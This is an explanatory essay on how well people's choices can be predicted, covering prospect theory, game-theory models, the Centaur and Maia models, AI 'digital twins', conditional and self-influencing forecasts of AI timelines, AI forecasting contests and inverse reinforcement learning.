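With the values that fit the Zurich data best, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525, people treat a 5% chance as if it were about 10%, a 50% chance as 33% and a 95% chance as 70%. These biases are systematic and would cause errors in a model that left them out. Including them greatly improves prospect theory's predictions.

| Prediction of a gamble's price | Mean squared error | Completeness |
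|---|---|---|
| Average payout (baseline) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

A theory that is 95% complete can still predict one person's answers poorly. The theory's typical error is about 8.2 (the square root of 67.38), and the lookup table's is about 8.1. Nearly all of the remaining error arises because different students value the same gamble differently, and no theory that ignores who is answering can remove it. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest grouping people by their answers to other gambles and predicting for each group separately.

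A theory may also score high on completeness because it is flexible enough to fit many different patterns of answers. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a measure called restrictiveness, which tests how well a theory fits randomly generated patterns. A score of 0 means that the theory can fit any pattern, and 1 means that it fits random patterns no better than a crude baseline. A popular version of prospect theory scores only 0.28 on gambles with two outcomes, so its success there is weak evidence that people think the way it describes, though it is more restrictive on gambles with more outcomes.

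### First moves in a game

Games are harder to predict, because each player has to guess what the other will do. In one game that Fudenberg and colleagues discuss, two players choose A, B or C at the same time. The table gives one player's points, and the other player's table is the same.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Play B | 20 | 80 | 0 |
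| Play C | 30 | 100 | 60 |

The standard prediction in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. In this game, the equilibrium is for both to play A. People often depart from equilibrium the first time they play a game, and behavioural economists have proposed several models of what people do instead.

In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses at random, and a level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player. Against a random opponent, A earns 40 points on average, B earns 33 and C earns 63, so a level-1 player chooses C. A level-2 player expects C and replies with A, which earns 70. The best reply to A is also A, so players at every higher level choose A. The cognitive hierarchy model is a variant in which the population contains players of different levels, and each player replies to a mixture of the levels below.

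Quantal response models apply the Boltzmann rule to games and assume that each player expects the other to be equally imperfect. With β at 0.05 per point, play in this game settles at 47% A, 9% B and 44% C. Against an opponent who plays in those proportions, A is worth about 50.7 points, B 16.3 and C 49.2. Putting those values into the Boltzmann rule returns the same proportions. As β rises, play approaches the Nash equilibrium. Level-k players calculate in an orderly but mistaken way, whereas quantal response players calculate correctly on average and then choose noisily. Researchers sometimes combine the two models.

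Fudenberg and colleagues tested the cognitive hierarchy model on 23,137 first moves in 486 games where players chose among three moves. Random guessing is wrong two-thirds of the time. In games where no move was always worse than another, the model was wrong 49% of the time and the lookup table 41%, so the model was 68% complete, meaning it achieved 68% of the lookup table's improvement over random guessing. In games where one move was much better than the rest against a random opponent, the model was wrong 28% of the time and the lookup table 27%, making the model 97% complete. In every game, the model's most likely move was the level-1 move, which is the best reply to a random opponent. Higher levels of reasoning therefore added nothing to these predictions, though they would matter for predicting what share of people choose each move.

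Some of the missing 32% was systematic. Liang recounts a study in which she and Fudenberg picked out the games that a machine-learning algorithm predicted correctly but the level-1 model did not. The players in those games were avoiding risky moves. Once the researchers added risk aversion to the level-1 model, it predicted as well as the algorithm.

Other behaviour has remained hard to predict from theory for longer. Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to invent sequences of eight coin flips that would pass as random, then tried to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. In theories of this behaviour, people switch between heads and tails too often, which makes the eighth flip partly predictable, but the best theory was only 24% complete. Liang reports a completeness of about 30% for a leading model of how people play the same game repeatedly. Machine-learning models also beat existing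 theories at predicting what share of people choose each of two gambles.

That advantage can disappear in a new setting. Liang reports that Andrews and colleagues found that machine-learning models predicted people's attitudes to risk better than economic models when the training and test data came from the same source, but worse when they came from different sources. The economic models did better where the new data involved different gambles. A model that scores well on familiar questions may therefore not be as good at predicting how people will respond to something new.

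### Learning from millions of choices

In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to cover much of experimental psychology with a single model. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants, in a collection called Psych-101. They then trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the text before it.

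On participants whose data it had not seen, Centaur's average log loss was 0.44 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.58 for the base Llama model and 0.56 for the specialised psychological models built for the individual experiments. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. The improvement is moderate, but *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) stresses that it extended to some tasks that were absent from the training data. It is unclear how much more accurate a model could be, because participants' earlier choices differ and few participants face exactly the same situation twice, so the limit can't be estimated from a table of choices made in identical situations.

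Critics mostly dispute what Centaur's accuracy means. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested it outside the range of ordinary experiments. It could recall as many as 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven, and could give reaction times of a millisecond. A model can evidently match people's choices in many experiments without sharing their limits. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) concerns the wider issue of the limits of prediction as explanation in cognitive science. Centaur can still help with explanation indirectly. *Predicting Program Comprehension* describes later work in which Binz and colleagues used Centaur as a target and revised a simple, readable model of a task until it predicted nearly as well. In effect, Centaur replaces the lookup table as a measure of how much regularity a theory has missed.

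Chess supplies even more data. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained a chess program called Maia to predict the move a person would make instead of the best move. They made nine versions, each trained on 12 million online games between players of similar strength. Maia matched 46% to 52% of human moves, depending on the version and the players. Stockfish, a conventional program that plays far better than any person, matched 33% to 41%. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on, so it had partly learned which mistakes are typical at each level. Its 2024 successor, Maia-2, replaced the nine versions with one model that takes the players' ratings into account, and matched slightly more moves.

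A rate of about 50% is better than it looks beside the 93% for phone users, because a chess position often offers 30 or more legal moves and has no easy default guess like predicting that a phone user will stay put. The best attainable rate is again unknown, because most positions after the opening have never occurred before, so nobody can count what a thousand players of the same strength did in them.

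### Copies of particular people

Prospect theory and the basic versions of Maia predict what a type of person would do. Several research groups have tried to build a "digital twin", a language model that answers as a specific individual would. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, in that person's place.

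The widely cited 85% figure for AI twins is a ratio. The twins gave the same answers as the people they were modeled on about 69% of the time. When those people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their own answers, and 69 divided by 81 is 0.85. IBM's *Meet your AI twin* describes the twins as "about as consistent" as the people were with themselves, but that would require a ratio of 100%.

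Dividing accuracy by people's own consistency is a sensible way to allow for noise, since no interview could reveal which answers someone will change on a whim. But a model can score above 100% on this measure. Suppose a person asked the same question repeatedly would say yes 80% of the time, at random. Two of their answers would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always predicted yes would be right 80% of the time and score 118% (0.80/0.68). The score should also be compared with a baseline. Twins given only basic demographic facts scored about 71% on the same scale, so the interviews added roughly 14 points.

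Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with new questions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They created a "digital twin" of each person by giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about their personality, abilities, finances and opinions. Then 1,784 of these people and their twins answered the same questions in 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a news article or accept an algorithm's role in hiring.

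Accuracy here means one minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who answered higher than other people also had twins that answered higher than other twins.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
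|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it answered at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing, but it answered as a language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.75 is much less impressive given that random answers score 0.63. The 500 questions raised accuracy by 0.014 compared with knowing nothing about the person, and by an insignificant 0.002 compared with knowing only the demographic facts. They improved the correlation more, but at 0.197 it is still low. If answers followed a bell curve, a twin with that correlation would correctly pick which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

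Peng and colleagues give an example of how twins can have the same average error but differ in correlation. Two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, and twins built from the full data might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by 1 point, but only the second pair puts the people in the right order. Correlations also depend on whether they are calculated across people or across questions. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations because they compared answers across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting which statements most people agree with, even if it cannot distinguish between people.

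To estimate how much better a twin could do with the same information, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on everything the twins had been given, plus up to 650 people's actual answers to each new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had been given no answers to the new questions, did as well as this model when it was trained on about 180 people. This makes the twins useful, and the results suggest that the main shortage is of informative data about people, as it may have been in the Fragile Families Challenge. A larger sample or a better method might exceed 0.29, so it is not a proven limit.

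Switching to other language models did not help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, up to Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation they found was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1, though they note that this could be due to its older base model or the way they formatted the questions. The study has since appeared in *Science Advances*, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reported that twins do not yet reproduce the views of the people they are modeled on. Models released later in 2026 may do better, but the same shortage of data would remain.

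### Good averages, poor individuals

A model can be bad at predicting individuals and good at predicting averages because some errors cancel. Suppose that a model's error for each person consists of a shared part b, which is the same for everybody, and a personal part, which varies independently from person to person with standard deviation σ. When the model predicts the average of n people, its expected squared error is

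b² + σ²/n

If b is zero and σ is 1, the typical error is 1 for a single person but only 0.03 for the average of 1,000 people. Forecasters of traffic, demand or election results routinely benefit from this. The shared error, b, doesn't shrink as the model covers more people, so systematic error matters far more than noise when forecasting averages.

The digital twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Simulating more twins would not have reduced this error, because the twins shared it. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten real people would estimate the human average roughly as well. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so they were a poor guide to the spread of opinion as well as the average.

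Some of the shared error came from the twins being more rational than their human originals, even though they had been given the originals' results on dozens of reasoning tests. The twins correctly answered factual questions that the originals got wrong, and were more likely to choose what to watch online in order to influence later recommendations. They also failed to show two well-known biases, the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding an inferior or an extreme option to a menu changes how people choose among the others.

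The exceptions were experiments probably described in the language model's training data. For example, people tend to stay with whatever option they start with, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment, but not in a new one that Peng and colleagues designed. A researcher who tested twins only on famous experiments would therefore wrongly conclude that they share people's biases in new situations.

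Users of twins would struggle to correct for these errors using their own judgement. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both the humans and the twins. The group's predictions matched the effect on humans, within the predictions' margin of error, in all five experiments, but matched the effect on twins in only two.

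## Do unpredictable people widen the range of futures a forecast must cover?

Human choice can expand the space of possible futures in two senses. A forecaster may have to give serious probability to more outcomes, or people may be able to bring about more outcomes by choosing them. These senses are easy to confuse because both can apply to the same case. If a government might slow down AI development, the forecaster has to consider a slowdown, and a slowdown is also something the government can choose.

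The outcomes a forecaster must consider can differ from the outcomes a person is able to choose. If the polls before a referendum are level, a forecaster has to take both results seriously, even though hardly any voter can expect to decide between them. A commuter who has never shown any sign of wanting to drive to the coast instead of going to work could do so any morning, but a forecaster can safely ignore that option.

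More choice can even make the future easier to predict. Before engineers dam a river, its level depends on the rain. Afterwards the dam's operator can choose among many levels, including some that would ruin the farms downstream, but normally keeps the river at about the same height all year.

### When individual choices cancel out

Suppose a million people each choose between two brands of soap by tossing a fair coin. Nobody can predict any of these choices better than chance, but the share of people who choose the first brand hardly varies. If p is the chance that each person chooses it and n is the number of people, the share's standard deviation is

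√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.25 / 1,000,000) = 0.0005

or 0.05 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the share will be within 0.1 percentage points of half.

This works only if the choices are independent. If any two people's choices have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the share for a large group is close to √(p(1 − p)ρ), and adding more people doesn't reduce it. With a correlation of just 0.01, two people make the same choice 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, a difference that would be hard to notice. But for a million people, the standard deviation of the share rises from 0.05 to about 5 percentage points, the same as for a hundred independent people. News, rumours and shared fears can create such correlations.

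Lasting differences between people narrow the range of outcomes. If half the customers always buy the first brand and half never do, its share is exactly half every time. In the Bonn traffic game, if all 18 drivers had chosen independently with the same probability of taking the side road, the number on it would have had a standard deviation of 2.0. The actual figure was between 1.5 and 1.9. Differing habits would explain this, as would players avoiding roads they expected others to take.

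An outcome that depends on whether a share crosses a threshold can be uncertain even when the share is predictable. If a million voters decide by tossing coins, the yes share will be very close to 50%, but either side could win. If each voter independently has a 51% chance of voting yes, yes is practically certain to win. With the correlation of 0.01 between voters, yes wins only about 58% of the time.

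Averaging also fails when few people decide. A person is pivotal if their choice alone settles the outcome. If a million other people vote by coin toss, a voter has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of breaking a tie. On a committee of nine, the chance is 27%, and a president who decides alone is always pivotal. A few companies and governments make many of the decisions that set the pace of AI development, so a forecaster can't expect those decisions to cancel out.

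### A decision that moves a date

A hypothetical forecast shows how much one decision can matter. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach some milestone in 2028, or in 2033 if governments agree to slow development down, which she gives a 30% chance. In either case, her estimate has a standard deviation of one year because of technical uncertainty.

Her average date is 2029.5. The variance of the date is the variance within each branch plus the variance between the branches:

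Var(date) = 1² + 0.3 × 0.7 × (2033 − 2028)² = 1 + 5.25 = 6.25

The total variance is 6.25, so the standard deviation is 2.5 years. The human decision contributes 5.25 of that variance, or 84%. Answering every technical question would reduce the standard deviation only to 2.3 years, while learning what governments would decide would reduce it to one year.

The average is also a poor estimate of when the milestone will arrive, because it falls between the branches. If the dates in each branch follow a bell curve, the milestone has about a 10% chance of arriving in the twelve months centred on the average, 2029.5, compared with 27% for the twelve months centred on 2028.

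How much a decision widens the forecast depends on its consequences as well as its unpredictability. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies shift computing power away from research that makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting this in January 2027, with a 15% cap, would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. If the slowdown in the invented forecast also lasted one year instead of five, the total standard deviation would be only 1.1 years, and the decision would account for 17% of the variance. The decision would be as hard to predict as before, with an entropy of 0.88 bits.

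### Forecasts with a condition attached

AI forecasts often set aside whether people will choose to slow development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. With that condition, they are in effect forecasting how soon the technology could arrive if developers went as fast as is technically feasible.

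The condition lets forecasters concentrate on questions for which they have technical evidence, such as an estimate by the research organisation METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. It also suits readers who are deciding whether to slow AI down, since they need to know what will happen if they don't. And it lets forecasters issue a warning that people can act on without proving the forecast wrong. The same post urges a pause in frontier AI development, and if companies and governments agreed to one, the forecast would not be wrong just because there were no superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

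It would not prove the forecast right either. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets have to refund bets on a conditional question if the condition isn't met. People could also disagree about what counts as "substantial". Larsen and Dean's proposal would mean a delay of one year, whereas Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown.

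The more serious problem is that assuming no slowdown leaves out most of the uncertainty. The invented forecast becomes 2028, give or take a year, instead of 2029.5, give or take two and a half years. Both are correct, but a reader who forgets the assumption will expect the milestone too early and with too much confidence. A forecaster can avoid this by also publishing the probability of a slowdown and the expected date if one happens.

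The condition doesn't make the technical part easy either. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for causal ones. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes because a bad economy helps them win, not because their victory harms the economy.

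AI timelines could have the same problem. Suppose that, without government intervention, AI is equally likely to reach a milestone in 2027 (fast progress) or 2031 (slow progress). Governments step in to slow it down 60% of the time if progress is fast and 20% of the time if it is slow. Only a third of the futures without intervention have fast progress, so the average date in those futures is 2029.7. If something prevented governments from ever stepping in, the average date would be 2029.0. The averages differ because the absence of a slowdown is evidence that progress was slow, while preventing a slowdown doesn't change how fast the technology would otherwise advance.

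Another approach is to describe what happens after each choice. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave their scenario *AI 2027* a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. They wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The endings show which futures they think people could reach, but don't imply that both are equally likely.

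### Forecasts that change the outcome

A widely read forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 might itself help cause a slowdown. Two papers from 1954 conclude that, under fairly broad conditions, a public forecast can be right even when people react to it. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* covers elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* covers economic forecasts.

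Suppose 52% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a poll, but some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe. If P is the published forecast, her actual share V is

V = 52 − 0.4 × (P − 50)

A pollster who publishes a forecast of 52% will be wrong, because people will react to it and the result will be 51.2%. She can allow for that reaction by publishing 51.4%, which will match the result.

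Some such forecast must exist if the outcome lies between fixed limits and changes smoothly with the forecast. Her share can't be below 0% or above 100%, so a forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low. Because the outcome changes without jumps, some forecast from 0% to 100% must match it. Finding that forecast is harder than showing it exists, because the pollster has to know how voters will react.

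A sudden jump in how voters respond to a forecast can make every public forecast wrong. Suppose the candidate gets 48% after any forecast above 50%, because her supporters relax, and 52% after any other forecast. No published number can then be correct, and the electorate behaves like Scriven's contrapredictive person, even though no voter is trying to defy the forecast. Large groups probably rarely behave this way. Some supporters relax at a forecast of 51% and others at 55%, so the candidate's vote share changes gradually as the forecast rises.

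Several different forecasts may also each come true if people believe them. If depositors expect few people to withdraw money from a bank, few will, but if they expect a rush, they will join it. A forecaster whom everyone believes could then choose the outcome by choosing which forecast to publish. Public forecasting can therefore increase the number of futures someone could bring about, even though each forecast, once published, leaves little doubt about the outcome.

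Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such feedback in a 2020 paper, also titled *Performative Prediction*. They studied predictors that repeatedly retrain on data influenced by their own earlier predictions. For well-behaved measures of error, they proved that the predictions settle if people react weakly enough. When the forecast is a single number scored by squared error, this means that moving the forecast by one point moves the outcome by less than one point.

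The pollster's case meets this condition. If a pollster who knew nothing about voters' reactions published each result as the next forecast, the forecasts would go from 52 to 51.2, then 51.5, then 51.4. If each extra point in the forecast instead lowered the candidate's result by 1.5 points, the correct forecast would be 50.8, but the same method would go from 52 to 49, then 53.5, then 46.8, missing by more each time. An accurate forecast can therefore exist even if learning from past errors leads away from it.

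Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish stable predictions from optimal ones. A stable prediction is the best one for the behaviour it produces, while an optimal prediction has the lowest error when each possible prediction is scored on the behaviour it would produce. A forecaster may get the lowest error by making people more predictable. Suppose a navigation app's forecast that a driver has a 50% chance of taking the main road would come true if published, and so would a forecast of 95%. Both forecasts are stable, but the average log loss is 1 bit for the 50% forecast and 0.29 bits for the 95% forecast. A company paid only for accuracy would publish the 95% forecast, whether or not the main road was better for the driver. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz as saying that you can be certain where someone will be tomorrow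 only by forcing them to be there.

### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

People who pursue goals can make the future easier to predict even when their individual actions are hard to predict. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a game between the chess champion Garry Kasparov and a much weaker player. Yudkowsky cannot predict Kasparov's moves, but he can confidently predict that Kasparov will win.

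An observer can predict how a skilled chess player's game will end without predicting the moves, because the player adjusts to surprises. Whatever the opponent does, Kasparov looks for a reply that leads towards a win, so many different games end the same way. Similarly, if a commuter takes the side road whenever the main road is jammed, an observer may struggle to predict her route but can be fairly sure that she will be at her desk by nine. A forecaster who treated her turns as random would think she could end up anywhere in the city.

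The argument is right about many forecasts. If a shortage of one kind of computer chip holds up AI companies, they will look for other chips, so the shortage may delay them less than a forecaster who ignored their goals would expect. But the argument works only when the forecaster knows what people want and nobody equally capable wants the opposite. Under the Elo chess rating system, a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent can expect about 91% of the available game points, while two equal players can expect 50% each, however strong they are. Disagreement about slowing down AI is more like a contest between strong players, so its outcome is much harder to forecast than it would be if everyone involved had the same goal.

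### How well AI systems forecast human affairs

AI systems now forecast many public events about as well as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals from the forecasting website Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935).

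Metaculus calculates the score on a yes-or-no question from the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

The score is the difference between the two teams' log losses, in natural logarithms, multiplied by 100. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20.03 means that the bots gave the correct answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did, while at −0.26 they gave it about a quarter of one percent less.

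Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best bots. Weak bots lowered the score, and bots that rely on the same language models presumably share many of their mistakes, which averaging cannot remove.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which Metaculus describes as its most popular tournament for people. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He reported that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on 20 August. An AI then won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*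 (2026). A win by one entrant among many owes more to luck than a team's average does, so Wilson's comparison is better evidence of how close bots and human forecasters are.

A third comparison, from the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test ForecastBench, gives a similar result. The test gives 100 points for perfect foresight and 50 for putting every event at 50%. Harford reports a score of 68.9 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, and 68.8 for the best AI systems. These scores are harder to interpret because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard the questions were. Both groups also fell well short of perfect foresight. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that later happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't.

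Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that many of the questions concern matters such as football goals and temperature records, not the unfamiliar political problems that its clients bring. It also questions whether the leading systems make their own forecasts or repackage market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested this on questions for which ForecastBench had given entrants a market price. After allowing for the number of entrants tested, none had demonstrably beaten that price. The superforecasters' median forecast was one of the two entries that came closest to doing so, so the result counts against them too.

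These contests also have few questions of the kind that would matter most for AI timelines. The spring questions that Metaculus used all resolved within a few months, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the bot tournament resolved no, so expecting little to change was often right. Some asked about totals across many people, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Others depended on a few people's decisions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. None of these questions tests whether AI can foresee a government's decision about AI several years ahead.

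Alexander says that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and that experts there think the systems still trail the best superforecasters. The institute is testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. The game is useful because nobody can do this with a real government, though a system that does well at it might still misjudge real politicians.

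Human and AI forecasters have both predicted AI progress poorly. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters said in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. AI has since solved one. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

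## How do algorithms infer goals from human behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wanted from a record of what they did. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) takes its statement of the problem from a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. An observer has measurements of a person's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the person could perceive, and a model of the environment, and must find the reward function that the person is trying to maximise. If the person is a commuter, the observer knows the road network and the chance of a jam, sees which way she turns at each junction, and has to work out how much she cares about speed, quiet streets or an early arrival.

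The observer also has to assume a model of the human. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats this model as a function that takes in rewards and outputs a policy. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm searches for rewards that, given this function, would have produced the observed policy.

An engineer could train a machine to copy the commuter's turns without inferring a reward function. But if the main road closes, her past turns don't show which way to go at junctions she has never used, whereas a reward function lets the engineer calculate a new route. Skalse and Abate point out that any reward function that reproduces the behaviour is good enough for imitation, but finding out what she values requires the correct one.

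### A person who never errs

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal. In lecture notes on the method, Oh shows what this implies when rewards depend only on the state a person is in. If the person takes action a* in state s, then for every other action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here s′ is a possible next state, and V(s′) is the total reward the person can expect from s′ onwards. The reward for being in s drops out because it is the same whatever the person does next.

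Once the policy is known, each V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so every observed choice puts linear constraints on them. A computer can solve these quickly, but there are too many solutions. As Mario Martin notes in another set of lecture slides, a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every action is then optimal. Ng and Russell chose the rewards that maximise the gap between the best and second-best actions, a tie-breaking rule that nothing in the data supports.

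If an algorithm assumes that people always act optimally, a single mistake can make it infer the wrong goal. Suppose a commuter's reward is −w for each minute of driving, and the algorithm must infer w. The main road takes 30 minutes and the side road 35. Her usual choice of the main road implies that w is zero or more. One morning, half asleep, she turns on to the side road, which is optimal only if w is zero or less. Only w = 0 fits both choices, so one slip in 200 mornings leads the algorithm to conclude that she doesn't care how long the drive takes.

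Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) say in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that observers quite often find no reward function that makes a person's behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. People make mistakes and respond to things the observer's model leaves out.

### Noisy choices with consequences

The Boltzmann rule allows for mistakes, but so far it has covered only single choices whose values are known. On a journey, the value of a turn depends on what comes after it. Researchers call this the turn's Q-value:

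Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The Boltzmann rule then uses Q-values in place of simple values:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over every action b available in state s.

Suppose arriving early is worth 10 to the commuter and arriving late is worth 5. The main road gets her there early unless she meets a jam, which happens one time in five. The side road always gets her there at a time worth 8. If γ is 0.9 and the driving itself has no reward, the main road's Q-value is 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 8.1 and the side road's is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. With β at 1, she takes the main road 71% of the time.

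Ramachandran and Amir calculate V as if the person will choose perfectly from the next step onwards, so the person in their model makes mistakes but never expects to.

### Weighing rival reward functions

Bayesian IRL gives each possible reward function a probability instead of looking for a single answer. It begins with a prior, the probability P(R) of each reward function R before seeing any behaviour, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

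P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

Multiplying the probabilities of the observed choices assumes that the person's policy stays the same and that each choice depends only on the current state.

Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between options A and B, and an observer considers two hypotheses: either A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, or the reverse. The observer initially considers both equally likely, and β is 1. A person who prefers A would choose it 73% of the time, and a person who prefers B would choose A 27% of the time, so a single choice of A raises the probability that the person prefers A from 50% to 73%. Each choice of A multiplies the odds that they prefer A by e, or about 2.72, and each choice of B divides the odds by e. After three As and one B, the odds are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. The B made a preference for A less likely, but it would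 have ruled that preference out if the observer had assumed that the person never errs.

Only the difference between the number of As and Bs matters here, so ten As and eight Bs also give an 88% probability that the person prefers A. That looks overconfident, since someone who values A at 2 and B at 1 would choose A about 13 times in 18 on average. Bayes' rule divides probability only among the hypotheses that the observer includes. If the observer had also included the hypothesis that A and B are equally good, and had given all three hypotheses the same prior, the probability of equal value would be 74% after these 18 choices.

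In realistic problems there are too many reward functions to list. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes a random walk through them, changing the rewards slightly at each step and accepting or rejecting the change according to how probable the new reward function is. Over time it visits each region of the space of reward functions in proportion to its probability. Working out the best policy for each candidate is the slow part, but a small change in rewards usually alters that policy very little, so the algorithm can start from the previous one.

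The prior can include knowledge about the problem. If the person is probably heading for a goal, for example, the prior can favour reward functions in which a few states are worth a lot and the rest very little. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs, in which the person is optimal, the whole policy is known, and most rewards are probably near zero under the prior. In that case, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average of the distribution, because several quite different reward functions may be about equally probable.

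The method was tested on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The average came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's method did. However, the tests used simulated agents instead of people. These agents either had not quite finished learning or planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

### From single turns to whole routes

Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles, and described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They assumed that a route's reward is a weighted sum of these counts, and looked for the weights.

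Their method requires the model to match the drivers' average counts. Many ways of distributing trips over routes would do this, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. As with single choices, this gives the Boltzmann rule, now applied to whole routes:

P(route) = exp(θ · f(route)) / Σ exp(θ · f(other route))

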